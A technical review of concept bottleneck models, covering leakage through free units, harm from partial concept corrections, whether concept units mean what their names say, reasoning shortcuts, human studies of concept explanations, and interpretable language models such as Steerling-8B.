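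A better test would be to switch off the free part and count the answers that change. Judging by the accuracy figures, many probably would. If the hybrid's concept units alone are no more accurate than the independent CBM, at 47.6%, switching off the free part must change at least 26% of all answers, which is more than a third of the number the hybrid gets right. The concept weights alone would not fully explain those answers.

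Espinosa Zarlenga responds to this kind of objection by arguing that partial explanations are still useful, and that even a CBM without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing. The second point is doubtful. The answers of such a CBM depend only on its concept values, so a person can reconstruct every one of them. When an answer is wrong, the concepts explain why the model gave it, but they cannot explain the correct answer. The choice is between a less accurate model whose errors a person can trace and a more accurate one whose reasons are partly hidden, and which is better depends on the use.

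He confirmed the effect of L_int on corrections with four more datasets. One of them, SUN, has 717 kinds of scene and only about 20 photographs of each, so he also tried switching off free units 75% of the time during training to stop them from memorising the photographs. On AwA2 with nine concepts, a jointly trained CBM without a free part was more accurate than the independent CBM at first, but its accuracy dropped as he began to correct concepts. Such a model stores its extra information in the values of the concept units, and each correction overwrites some of it.

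### Harm on the way to a full correction

The ordinary task loss applies to the answer when no concepts have been corrected, and L_int applies to the answer after a person has corrected all of them. Neither term covers cases where only some concepts are corrected, even though few people would check every one. With 50 concepts, there are about 10¹⁵ possible sets of corrected concepts.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, examine these intermediate cases. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the co-authors, so the paper is partly a revision of his own proposal. They define the harm of correcting a set S of concepts as the change in the model's average loss:

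harm(S) = average loss after correcting S − average loss with no corrections.

A positive value means the corrections made the answers worse on average. By their theorem, this harm can be arbitrarily large even when sufficiency holds almost exactly and localisation holds exactly.

The proof uses two coin tosses, C and U, each 0 or 1. C is the labelled concept, and U is unlabelled but also needed for the task. The correct answer is Y = C + bU, where b is a large number. The encoder's prediction Ĉ is wrong with probability p. The free unit Z is 1 if Ĉ and U differ and 0 if they agree, so the predictor has to compare Z with the concept unit to recover U.

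In an example with b = 100, C = 1 and U = 0, the correct answer is 1. The encoder wrongly predicts Ĉ = 0. Since Ĉ and U agree, Z = 0. The predictor compares the two zeros, correctly infers U = 0, and answers 0, which is off by 1. An expert then corrects the concept to 1. Z is still 0, so it now differs from the concept unit, and the predictor wrongly infers U = 1. It answers 1 + 100 = 101, which is off by 100.

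Across all cases, the correction raises the average squared error from p to b²p. If the encoder is wrong 1% of the time and b = 100, the error rises from 0.01 to 100, even though the free part falls short of sufficiency by only 0.08 of the one bit in U. With a small enough p and a large enough b, the shortfall can be arbitrarily close to zero while the error after correction is arbitrarily large.

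The theorem covers only approximate sufficiency, because the shortfall in this construction is above zero whenever the encoder makes mistakes. It also relies on squared error, which has no upper bound. If one counts wrong answers instead, the correction does no harm in this example, because it makes small errors huge but adds no new ones, so the share of wrong answers stays at p.

The example is also a weaker objection to L_int than to the two conditions. L_int penalises the error after correction, b²p, so training with it would strongly favour a different free unit, such as one that stored U directly and reduced that error to zero. The theorem therefore shows that a small shortfall in bits does not guarantee a small loss. Experiments are needed to test whether L_int protects people who correct only some concepts.

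To discourage harm along the way, Verghese and colleagues add a penalty on each step that makes the answer worse:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after correcting one more concept − loss before).

The training procedure samples random steps, from the first correction to the last. It blocks the penalty's gradient at the concept predictions, so the penalty can change only the free part and the predictor.

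In the opening example, the penalty falls to zero once the free unit's value drops to 0.4. The answer is then 0.6 before the correction and 1.4 after it, and both are off by 0.4. So the penalty alone can stop a correction from doing harm without making it useful, which is a reason to combine it with L_int.

Verghese and colleagues found similar results in simulations with five known concepts and between 2 and 15 unknown ones, where they could test every set of corrections and all 120 orders of making them. Without L_int or the stepwise penalty, 84% of the orders were harmful. L_int made a full correction beneficial on average, but intermediate steps could still cause harm. Adding the stepwise penalty reduced the largest intermediate harm by up to 99.7%. The penalty alone was less effective than L_int at preventing harm after a full correction.

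On CUB, they drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts and trained Hybrid CBMs with 32 free units on each set. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without extra loss terms, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With L_int, it lowered the average loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through at least one harmful state. Adding the stepwise penalty reduced this share to 51.4%. Accuracy without corrections stayed near 78% throughout.

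The harm itself was very small. For each set of concepts, Verghese and colleagues recorded the largest harm at any intermediate step in the 512 orders. This averaged 0.0054 with L_int and 0.0004 with both losses. Harm here means a rise in the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct species, so 0.0054 is equivalent to that probability falling from 50% to 49.7%. The share of harmful orders is high partly because any average rise above 0.00000001 counts as harm. However, these figures are averages over all the test photographs, and a correction may do much more damage to a single one.

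The benefits were just as small. With L_int, correcting all 50 concepts improved the loss by only 0.0019, so corrections hardly helped or hurt these models. A low rate of harm is good only if corrections also bring a clear benefit, because a model that ignored its concept units would have no harmful steps but would be useless to an expert.

The labels may partly explain both results. Verghese and colleagues used the crowdworkers' labels for each photograph, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga used the cleaned labels for each species. With uncleaned labels, some "corrections" replace a correct prediction with a wrong label. In an earlier experiment, Zabounidis and colleagues found that supplying such labels lowered even a plain CBM's accuracy.

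They attribute the harm to the predictor learning which free values usually accompany which concept predictions, including wrong ones. A correction changes the concepts but not the free values, so it produces combinations that never occurred in training. This fits the finding that harm was greater when the concepts left out more of the information the task needs. Harm can also occur in a model without a free part if a person corrects one concept but leaves a related one wrong. Real experts would not choose concepts at random, so the rate of harm in practice could be higher or lower.

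### A free part that changes with the concepts

In all the models so far, the free part stays the same when a person corrects a concept. The residual stochastic concept bottleneck model (Res-SCBM) updates it. If the opening model had learned that its free unit tends to be high when its concept prediction is too low, it could use a correction to adjust the free unit:

new free value = 0.8 + β·(1 − 0.2),

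where β is the covariance between the two units divided by the variance of the concept unit. With β = −1, the free value becomes 0 and the corrected answer is 1.0, as it should be.

Marcou and colleagues apply this idea to many units at once. For each image, their model predicts a joint normal distribution over the scores of all the concept units and free units. When a person corrects some of the concepts, the standard formula for conditional distributions updates the rest:

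new mean of free scores = μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (corrected concept scores − μ_c).

μ_c and μ_r are the original means for the concepts and the free part, Σ_cc is the covariance among the concepts, and Σ_rc is the covariance between the free part and the concepts. The model then turns each score into a probability and draws a 0 or a 1, so the predictor receives only hard values. Training includes L_int, which it computes after updating the free part.

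The table shows accuracy without corrections on the two incomplete datasets. The stochastic CBM, an earlier model, links the concepts to one another in the same way but has no free part. Res-SCBM has 20 free units.

| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Linear predictor given the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Hard CBM | 47.9% | 68.2% |
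| Stochastic CBM | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| CEM | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Res-SCBM without L_int | 64.4% | 91.9% |
| Res-SCBM | 68.2% | 91.8% |

On the animal task, Res-SCBM is almost 16 points more accurate than a linear predictor given the true concepts, so its free units must hold information that the nine concepts lack. On the bird task, the true concepts alone would allow higher accuracy than any of the models achieved, so the free units there probably compensate mainly for errors in the concept predictions.

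Res-SCBM also responded well to corrections. When Marcou and colleagues corrected all 22 bird concepts, its accuracy was above 90%, close to CEM's. It did better than CEM when they corrected only a few, which matters in practice because an expert rarely has time to correct more.

Updating the free part was not enough to keep a larger Res-SCBM responsive to corrections. With 500 free units instead of 20 and no L_int, accuracy stayed almost flat as more concepts were corrected. With L_int, the model improved about as much with 500 free units as with 20. L_int therefore seems to matter more than the joint distribution. The paper does not compare Res-SCBM with an otherwise identical model whose free part stays fixed, so it is unclear how much the updating contributes.

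The update may often be weak because it depends on the covariance that the model predicts within a single image. Marcou and colleagues point out that this covariance can be small even when concepts and free units vary together from one image to the next. The covariance matrix also grows quickly with the number of free units. With 22 concepts, it has 903 distinct entries for 20 free units and 136,503 for 500.

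Spreading a correction to other units can also introduce errors. On both versions of the animal dataset, the first few corrections slightly lowered the concepts' ranking score, which recovered only with further corrections. Task accuracy rose overall, but these curves average over random choices of concepts, so they could hide harmful steps like those Verghese and colleagues counted.

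## Whether the labelled units mean what experts mean

An expert who corrects a "wing colour" unit assumes that it responds to the colour of the wing. High concept accuracy does not confirm this. On CUB, a unit that detects the species can give the right wing colour for every bird without using the wing, but it will be wrong about a bird with unusual wings. A unit can fail to match its name because it uses the wrong part of the image, because training never forced it to have its intended meaning, or because it learned from poor labels.

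### Where concept predictors look

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. They trained plain CBMs on the bird photographs, both jointly and independently, and made maps for concepts that both models had predicted correctly. In both models, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. None of the three saliency methods they tried singled out the leg for "leg colour".

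Independent training therefore did not make the units respond to the right region of the image, although it does limit leakage. The same paper shows the effect on leakage in knee models with only one concept each. Depending on the concept, the jointly trained models predicted the grade with an error of 0.44 to 0.50, lower than the 0.59 to 0.80 obtained from the concept's true value alone. The independently trained models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, about the same as those from the true value.

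Saliency maps alone are weak evidence. A network may need information from the whole bird to find its wing, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead changed the images and measured how the concept predictions responded.

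They began with artificial images that had between one and eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The shapes were independent of one another, so a unit for the left-hand shape could gain nothing from looking at the right-hand one. Once the models predicted every concept correctly, the researchers searched for the most damaging change outside each concept's own region:

max over x′ of |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|, with x′ = x inside the region of concept j.

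On a scale from 0 to 1, a unit that used only its own region would score 0. The average score was at least 0.4 in every model and above 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Depth affected the score more than the number of weights did. The scores come from worst-case changes that may not resemble any real image, so a high score shows that distant pixels can affect a unit but not how often they do in practice.

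A milder test hides part of the image. If a unit tracks the tail, hiding the tail should change its output, and hiding the head should not. Each cell of the table gives the average change when the concept's own part is hidden, followed by the change when an unrelated part is hidden.

| Images | CBM | CEM | Probabilistic CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles and squares | 0.500 / 0.052 | 0.380 / 0.355 | 0.384 / 0.329 |
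| Birds (CUB) | 0.113 / 0.107 | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.008 / 0.007 |
| Everyday scenes (COCO) | 0.144 / 0.095 | 0.024 / 0.020 | 0.024 / 0.008 |

On the artificial images, the plain CBM came very close to the ideal change of 0.5. The ideal is 0.5 because a fixed guess about a shape that isn't visible is wrong half the time. Yet the same model had the worst possible score, 1.0, in the search for damaging changes. A unit can therefore use the right region on ordinary images and still be easily disturbed by changes elsewhere in the image.

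In the bird images, hiding the body part that a concept describes had hardly more effect than hiding a different part. Raman and colleagues explain that the models infer the colour of a hidden tail from the body or the head. They consider CEMs and probabilistic CBMs promising because both were harder to disturb in the worst-case search, with scores of 0.72 and 0.64. But their table shows that on the artificial images, both models responded almost as much to an unrelated shape as to the right one.

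The bird labels describe the species rather than the individual photo, so when a bird's tail is hidden, a model has to predict the tail's colour from something else.

Correlated concepts make such substitutes accurate. Suppose that s other concepts can serve as clues to a hidden one. Each clue is present in at least a share p of the images and, when present, gives the wrong value with a probability of at most e. Raman and colleagues show that a predictor using only the clues can have an error of at most

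e + (1 − p)ˢ.

The second term is the chance that no clue is present, if the clues occur independently. With five clues, each present in half the images and wrong 2% of the time, the bound is 0.02 + 0.03, so a unit could be about 95% accurate without using its own part of the image.

More varied training data helped. Raman and colleagues compared images with the same true value for a concept and recorded the largest difference between the model's predictions. This difference was smaller for models trained on more combinations of concepts, on the artificial images, the birds and the everyday scenes. With cleaned labels, CUB's 200 species provide at most 200 combinations of the 112 attributes, so the dataset offers little of this benefit.

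### Correct answers from the wrong concepts

When some concepts have no labels, their units are trained only on the final answers. The model can then learn a reasoning shortcut, in which it reaches the right answers using the wrong concepts. For example, a driving model that must stop for both pedestrians and red lights can confuse the two and still give the right answer on every training example.

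For example, suppose a model reads two handwritten digits with the same digit reader and adds the readings. Its training data contain only two kinds of pair.

| Digits in the images | Correct answer | Correct reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 7 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 4 + 3 = 7 |

The swapped reader misreads every digit but still gets every answer right. Test data with the same kinds of pair would not expose the error, but pairing a 1 with a 3 would, because the model would compute 2 + 4 = 6 instead of 4.

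The swap is one of many solutions. If the reader labels a 1 as x, it must label a 2 as 3 − x. If it labels a 3 as y, it must label a 4 as 7 − y. With labels from 0 to 9, x can take four values and y eight, so 32 readers fit the training data, and only one is correct. The next table shows how many remain after adding different kinds of information.

| Added information | Consequence | Readers left |
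|---|---|---|
| Different digits must get different readings | Rules out overlaps, but not the swap | 16 |
| A concept label for a 1 | x = 1 | 8 |
| Concept labels for a 1 and a 3 | x = 1, y = 3 | 1 |
| The pair 1 and 3, with answer 4 | x + y = 4 | 4 |
| The pair 1 and 1, with answer 2 | 2x = 2 | 8 |
| Both of these pairs | x = 1, y = 3 | 1 |

Two well-chosen concept labels are enough to determine how the model must read the digits, and so are two well-chosen pairs without any concept labels. If the training data include every digit paired with itself, each answer is twice the digit, so only one reading is possible. Digit addition therefore has no shortcuts when the training data include all pairs.

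This example fixes the rule in advance, but a CBM usually learns its predictor too. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, analyse that harder case. Let a be the function from the true concepts g to the learned ones, b the learned predictor and b* the correct rule. The model has its intended meaning if each learned concept corresponds to one true concept, apart from a change of name, and b reverses the renaming before applying the correct rule. The number of shortcuts is then

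(number of pairs (a, b) with b(a(g)) = b*(g) for every g in the training data) − (number of pairs with the intended meaning).

If this number is zero, their theorem guarantees that the concepts have their intended meaning in every model that fits the data perfectly. The theorem assumes that the image determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that the predictor does no better by spreading its probability over several concept values. The second assumption fails when the concept set is incomplete, and adding a free part creates new shortcuts. In the digit example, one free unit that distinguished the two kinds of pair would give every answer without the model reading any digits.

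A model has far more possible shortcuts when it learns the rule than when the rule is fixed. When the task is to say whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 shortcuts with the rule fixed and about 100,000 with the rule learned. The figures depend on how one counts, and a direct count with a shared reader and the digits 0 to 3 gives 31 and 55,296. Both counts show a more than thousandfold increase, although many of these shortcuts differ only in how the predictor would treat readings that never occur.

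Their experimental results agreed with the theory. On the addition task, a CBM trained without concept labels had F1 scores of 0.98 for its answers and 0.99 for its concepts, after the researchers matched the learned concepts to the true ones. On the odd-or-even task, it scored 0.90 for answers but 0.09 for concepts. A model given the correct rule scored only 0.43 for concepts, because knowing whether a sum is odd does not reveal the digits.

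They then tested which labels help. For the odd-or-even task, they left every pair with an even digit first and an odd digit second out of the training data, and used a second test set containing only such pairs. In "rule training", the predictor also learned from true concept values paired with correct answers, much like with the extra loss L_int that Espinosa Zarlenga uses for corrections. The table shows F1 scores for the answers.

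| Concept labels | Rule training | Familiar kinds of pair | New kind of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| No | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes | No | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Concept labels correct the reader, but the predictor can still learn a rule that works only for familiar pairs. Rule training corrects this problem in the predictor, but it doesn't help if the reader supplies the wrong digits. With both, the predictor scored only 0.69 on the new pairs even when given the true digits, so it had not fully learned the rule.

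Methods that need no labels helped much less. Bortolotti and colleagues tried reconstructing the image from the concepts, spreading predictions evenly over the concept values, and contrastive learning, which trains a model to give altered copies of an image the same concepts. Only contrastive learning clearly helped. It stopped the model from merging different digits into one concept, but did not make the concepts more accurate. Keeping digits apart is not enough, because the swapped reader in the digit example also gives each digit its own reading.

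### Labels from models instead of experts

Concept labels are expensive, so many recent CBMs get them from vision-language models, which relate images to text. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compares such labels with human ones for the same list of concepts. The table gives precision first, then recall. Precision falls when the model assigns concepts that are absent from the human labels, and recall falls when it misses concepts that are in them.

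| Source of labels | Artificial shapes (Shapes3D) | Faces (CelebA) | Birds (CUB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

No model was reliable on all three datasets. Results were worst on simple coloured shapes, probably because computer-made pictures differ from the photographs these models trained on. A designer therefore can't judge label quality by how easy the concepts look to a person. The human labels are also an imperfect standard, since crowdworkers supplied those for CUB.

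Poor concepts often had little effect on the accuracy of the answers. For bird species, a label-free CBM, which learns its concepts from CLIP's similarity scores, had an F1 score of 0.68 and a CBM with human labels had 0.69, but their concept scores were 0.25 and 0.91. On the faces, every model scored at least 0.95 at predicting whether the label was "male", but the concept scores were at most 0.51 without human labels and 0.75 with them. The paper describes the concept score as an ordinary ranking score, on which guessing gives 0.5. A score of 0.25 would mean that the units rank most images backwards, so the scale may be different, but the gap between the models is still large.

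Raman and colleagues also tested a label-free CBM on the birds. Hiding the relevant part of the bird changed the model's concept predictions by 0.053, and hiding an unrelated part changed them by 0.052.

The vision-language models in this comparison are small by the standards of 2026, and the researchers left larger ones to future work because of their cost. Better models should produce better labels, but bad labels would still be almost impossible to detect from task accuracy. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 follow-up that refines such models with a small number of human annotations. The digit example suggests that a few labels can help a lot if they cover the cases that the answers leave open.

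### What people gain from concept explanations

Bogani and colleagues tested plain CBMs as advisers in two studies with 705 members of the public. Participants classified ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or ten photographs as one of two sparrow species. Each model showed six concepts, and the researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight of the ten. They used only bird photographs in which all six concepts were visible, and checked the labels by hand. The table gives the participants' accuracy.

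| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that participants could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing participants concepts improved their accuracy compared with no support, but the further gain over showing only the model's answer was not statistically significant in either study. Concepts did reduce over-trust in one case. When the model misclassified an email, participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer.

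People also corrected far fewer concepts than simulated experts do. They changed 22% of the wrong concepts in the email task and 33% in the bird task, along with 9% and 5% of the correct ones. About a third of those who could change concepts never did. Without these participants, accuracy on the birds rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the answer alone, but the people who remained may have been more motivated to begin with. Bogani and colleagues think motivation cannot explain the whole gap, because the same exclusion made no difference for the emails, but motivation could matter more in an unfamiliar task.

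Among participants who changed concepts, ratings fell on one of eight questions about trust, the one asking whether the system could outperform a novice. The drop may be sensible, since the model was wrong on a fifth of the items.

Specialists have taken part in fewer such tests. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each. A CBM with 22 clinical concepts gave a second opinion and was correct on seven of the ten. Seven of the doctors changed concepts, making 93 changes in total, 14 of which altered the model's answer. About half the changes looked like corrections, and the rest like experiments to see how the model would respond.

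Furby and colleagues ran a parallel study in which 104 people played blackjack with a CBM's advice. Across the two studies, concept explanations brought people's decisions closer to the model's but did not significantly improve accuracy. Changing concepts often increased people's trust, which was sometimes misplaced. As Bogani and colleagues point out, every doctor in the skin study could see and change the concepts, so the study cannot separate the effect of the concepts from that of the model's answer. Both teams used plain CBMs, so neither tested how people cope with a free part, which can make a correct change useless or harmful.

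Larger studies of dermatologists have used systems that explain a diagnosis with the features doctors themselves look for. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that such explanations increased confidence and trust compared with a system that gave none, but neither increase is a benefit if the system is wrong.

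A follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), did find that explanations raised accuracy, by 2.8 percentage points over the system's answer alone. Each dermatologist judged 16 images, so this is roughly one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. The gain was significant among the 51 who took part by webcam (77.8% to 81.0%) but not in another group of 25, and it did not depend on experience. Eye tracking, an indirect measure of effort, showed that the dermatologists' eyes fixed on more points when they disagreed with the system, so disagreement may take more time as well as more attention.

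The type of explanation also seems to matter. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes two studies in which groups of ten radiologists reading prostate scans benefited little from maps of important pixels. In a third study, seven radiologists used interactive concept explanations for the same kind of scan and scored the scans more accurately. These studies were small and differed in design, so this is only a hint that concept explanations work better. In the largest concept study in the review, 46 participants at six hospitals judged the explanations useful in 75% of cases, but that rating doesn't show that the explanations improved their decisions.

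Research on other kinds of explanation gives reason for caution. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues gave ten sonographers a model that estimates the age of a fetus and explains its estimates by comparison with typical examples. Seeing the estimates cut the sonographers' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding the explanations reduced it only to 14.3 days, which was not a significant further improvement, and some sonographers did worse with the explanations.

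Fluent text can be especially persuasive. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 healthcare practitioners over-relied on a chest X-ray system when it gave text explanations, and did so less when it also highlighted parts of the image. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports similar results from a *Nature Medicine* paper of August 2026, in which explanations from language models raised users' confidence even when the model was wrong. Clinicians resisted wrong advice better than other users, but they performed best when they saw only the prediction. People relied more on the system if they saw its explanation before forming their own view, so the paper suggests asking them to commit to an initial diagnosis first.

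## Language models with supervised and discovered concepts

Most of the models so far classify images. A language model writes text, which can be about anything, so no list of concepts will contain all the information it needs. It must also learn features outside the list, and its output may depend mostly on them.

### From classifiers to generators

*Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) adds a concept layer to three kinds of image-generating model. The layer has a known channel, which is trained on concept labels such as "smiling", and an unknown channel for everything else needed to generate the image. An extra loss pushes the vectors of the two channels towards right angles, to discourage overlap between the unknown channel and the known concepts. A person can steer the model by setting a known concept and then generating an image. In some of the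 paper's comparisons, this was ten times as effective as the alternatives.

A follow-up, *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (2025), applies the idea to proteins, which are chains of amino acids. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden amino acids. Here the concepts are properties of the protein, and a linear final step connects them to the predicted amino acids. Changing a concept's value shifted that property in the generated proteins three times as much as the baseline methods did. Software can calculate many of these properties from the sequence, so the labels and results are easier to check than they are for text.

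*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CB-LLM, which both classifies and generates text. For generation, the model has a free layer beside the concept layer. During training, a small classifier learns to detect the concept from the free layer, while the free layer learns to make that classifier fail. This is a stronger requirement than orthogonality because it targets whatever the classifier can detect. Without this adversarial training, setting a concept changed the generated text less reliably.

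CB-LLM used short lists of concepts for particular datasets, such as world, sport, business and technology for news stories. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the technical report for Steerling-8B, calls such lists far too narrow to supervise a model trained on web pages, code and scientific writing. Steerling-8B is a language model with 8 billion parameters and more than 33,000 labelled concepts. Guide Labs had published its weights four months before the report, with a shorter announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026). All the Steerling test results below come from Guide Labs itself.

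### A library of machine-written concepts

Nobody could label by hand the 1.5 trillion tokens in the annotated corpus (a token is a word or part of a word). Guide Labs therefore built Atlas, an automatic pipeline with three stages:

- Mistral-Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, read 44 million short passages and gave each about 10 to 15 tags in its own words. This produced about 14 million different tags.
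- The pipeline sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. Mistral-Small wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster, and the pipeline merged near-duplicates.
- A smaller model learned from these results to assign concepts to any passage, and then labelled all 11 billion passages in the corpus.

The final list has 33,732 labels. About 33,606 are topics, such as "Mindfulness and relaxation", and the others describe tone, references to demographic groups, and matters related to AI alignment.

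The third stage's labels are approximate, although training treats them as true. Guide Labs had Mistral-Small, the model that had written the tags and concept names, rate the labels from 1 to 5, where 2 means that the concept is weakly connected to the passage and 3 that it is moderately present. The labels averaged 2.94, compared with 3.50 for concepts that came directly from the tags. Human raters gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral-Small on small matched samples from the first two stages. Mistral-Small also scored several of the later tests, so if it consistently misunderstands a topic, the automatic checks are unlikely to reveal it.

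A separate study tested whether people recognise the concepts. For each concept, Guide Labs listed the words that are unusually common in its passages, using

lift = P(word | concept) / P(word).

A word that makes up one in 1,000 words overall but one in 50 in the concept's passages has a lift of 20. Nine people saw only these word lists for 100 concepts and wrote a name for each. They judged 55% of the lists recognisable as a concept, 27% borderline and 17% incoherent. Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from.

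| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the subject catalogue | 2.08 |

The raters clearly preferred the right names to the wrong ones. The machine-written names' lead over the human ones is less impressive, because Mistral-Small had seen 50 to 100 tags for each cluster, while the people had seen only the word lists. The study also covered only 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the library. Most importantly, it tested whether a name fits a list of words from the corpus, not whether the unit with that name in Steerling responds to the concept.

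### One score as a sum of three terms

Most language models write one token at a time, from left to right. Steerling instead starts with a block of 64 masked positions and fills them in over several steps, and then moves to the next block. For each position, the main network (a transformer) computes a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would pass h straight to a final linear layer, which gives every possible token a score. Steerling first splits it into three terms:

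h = k̂ + û + ε.

The known term k̂ is a weighted sum of vectors, one for each labelled concept:

k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ,

where Kᵢ is the vector for concept i and kᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the model detects that concept. The discovered term û has the same form, with 101,196 concepts that have no labels. The leftover ε is whatever remains:

ε = h − k̂ − û.

In the terms used for earlier models, k̂ is the expert part, while û and ε together form the free part.

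Because the final layer is linear, the score of a token y is also a sum of three terms:

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y,

where W_y is the list of weights for that token. To see how this works, take a hidden state with only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and let the weights for the token "stock" be (2, 1), so that its score is 2×2 + 1×1 = 5. The model detects the known concept "investing" with a strength of 0.9. The middle columns use (1, 0) as that concept's vector. The last two replace it with an arbitrary vector, (0, 1).

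| Term | Value | Contribution to the score | Value with the arbitrary vector | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known ("investing") | (0.9, 0) | 1.8 | (0, 0.9) | 0.9 |
| Discovered | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.7 | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.7 |
| Leftover | (0.9, 0.7) | 2.5 | (1.8, −0.2) | 3.4 |
| Sum | (2, 1) | 5.0 | (2, 1) | 5.0 |

The contributions add up to exactly 5 in both cases, even though the second concept vector is meaningless. The leftover is defined as h minus the other two terms, so it offsets any error in them. The second predictor in PCBM-h can make up for meaningless concepts in the same way.

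Guide Labs says the exact decomposition makes concept explanations faithful, but acknowledges in an appendix that the three terms always sum to h. Steerling also keeps the leftover when it generates text, so removing the whole concept module would not change its outputs in normal use. The module can still matter because it shapes h during training and lets a person change one concept while holding the other terms fixed. Concept explanations are less informative when more of the score comes from the leftover.

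### Four losses and their gradients

Steerling learns from the sum of four losses, which all have a weight of 1 in the main training run.

| Loss | What it penalises | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model loss | Wrong predictions for masked tokens | The transformer and the known concepts |
| Concept loss | Wrong concepts for a passage | The transformer and the known concepts |
| Reconstruction loss | The difference between û and what the true known concepts leave unexplained | Only the discovered concepts |
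| Independence loss | Covariance between k̂ and û | Only the discovered concepts |

The concept loss has to deal with labels that apply to a passage and not to individual tokens. It combines the strengths at all the tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

k_passage = 1 − Π (over tokens t) of (1 − k_t).

With strengths of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 at three tokens, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.84, so one clear detection is enough, as intended. But 150 tokens with a strength of only 0.02 each give 0.95, so a unit can match the label without locating the concept anywhere. The loss also treats every unlabeled concept as absent, even though the Atlas labels cover only what the annotator found.

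The reconstruction loss gives the discovered concepts a target. If k̂_true is the known term computed from the labels, the target is

û_target = h − k̂_true,

which would leave nothing for ε. The discovered part is detached before it joins the sum, so the language-model error does not pass back through it. The discovered concepts thus learn to fill in the rest of h, and the language-model loss affects them only by changing h.

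The language-model loss has no such barrier on the known side, where leakage usually enters in joint training. However, the definition of the leftover limits this route. When all three terms are present and training has replaced none of them, k̂ is added once and subtracted once, inside ε, so a change to a concept's vector cancels out and the prediction error can't train that vector. The error can train it when dropout removes the leftover, at a rate of 10% in the main run, and probably also when training replaces the predicted concepts with true ones. The error can always change h, from which the model computes the concept strengths.

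Training makes those replacements less often over time. At the start, the model always uses the true known concepts, and their share falls to half by the middle of the main run. The discovered term is likewise always replaced with its target at first, and that share falls to half by the end of the run. When training replaces both terms, their sum is k̂_true + (h − k̂_true) = h, so early on Steerling learns to predict tokens much like an ordinary language model while its concept units learn alongside. In a shorter second stage, the share of true concepts falls to zero.

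Guide Labs tested the schedule on a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion parameters besides the concept module. In one version the share of true concepts stayed at half, and in the other it fell to zero. The two versions predicted text equally well. The judge rated, from 1 to 5, whether the tokens that each concept's vector promotes fit the concept's name. The average rating rose to about 3.7 when the share stayed at half, but stalled near 2.6 when the share fell to zero. The cancellation could explain this, because without true concepts the prediction error rarely reaches the concept vectors. If so, the labels in the schedule both protect the concepts from leakage and supply much of the signal that gives the vectors their meaning.

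The independence loss was less stable. In the main run it was low at first but rose sharply in the final third, as the known and discovered terms came to hold overlapping information. Guide Labs attributes this to heavier masking and to the falling share of true concepts. In the second stage, Guide Labs added a penalty on covariance between the leftover and the known term, and the loss fell from 1.91 to 1.55. This number is hard to interpret because it measures covariance, which depends on scale. Halving û would cut the loss to a quarter without removing any overlap. Like other penalties on covariance, it also misses nonlinear dependence.

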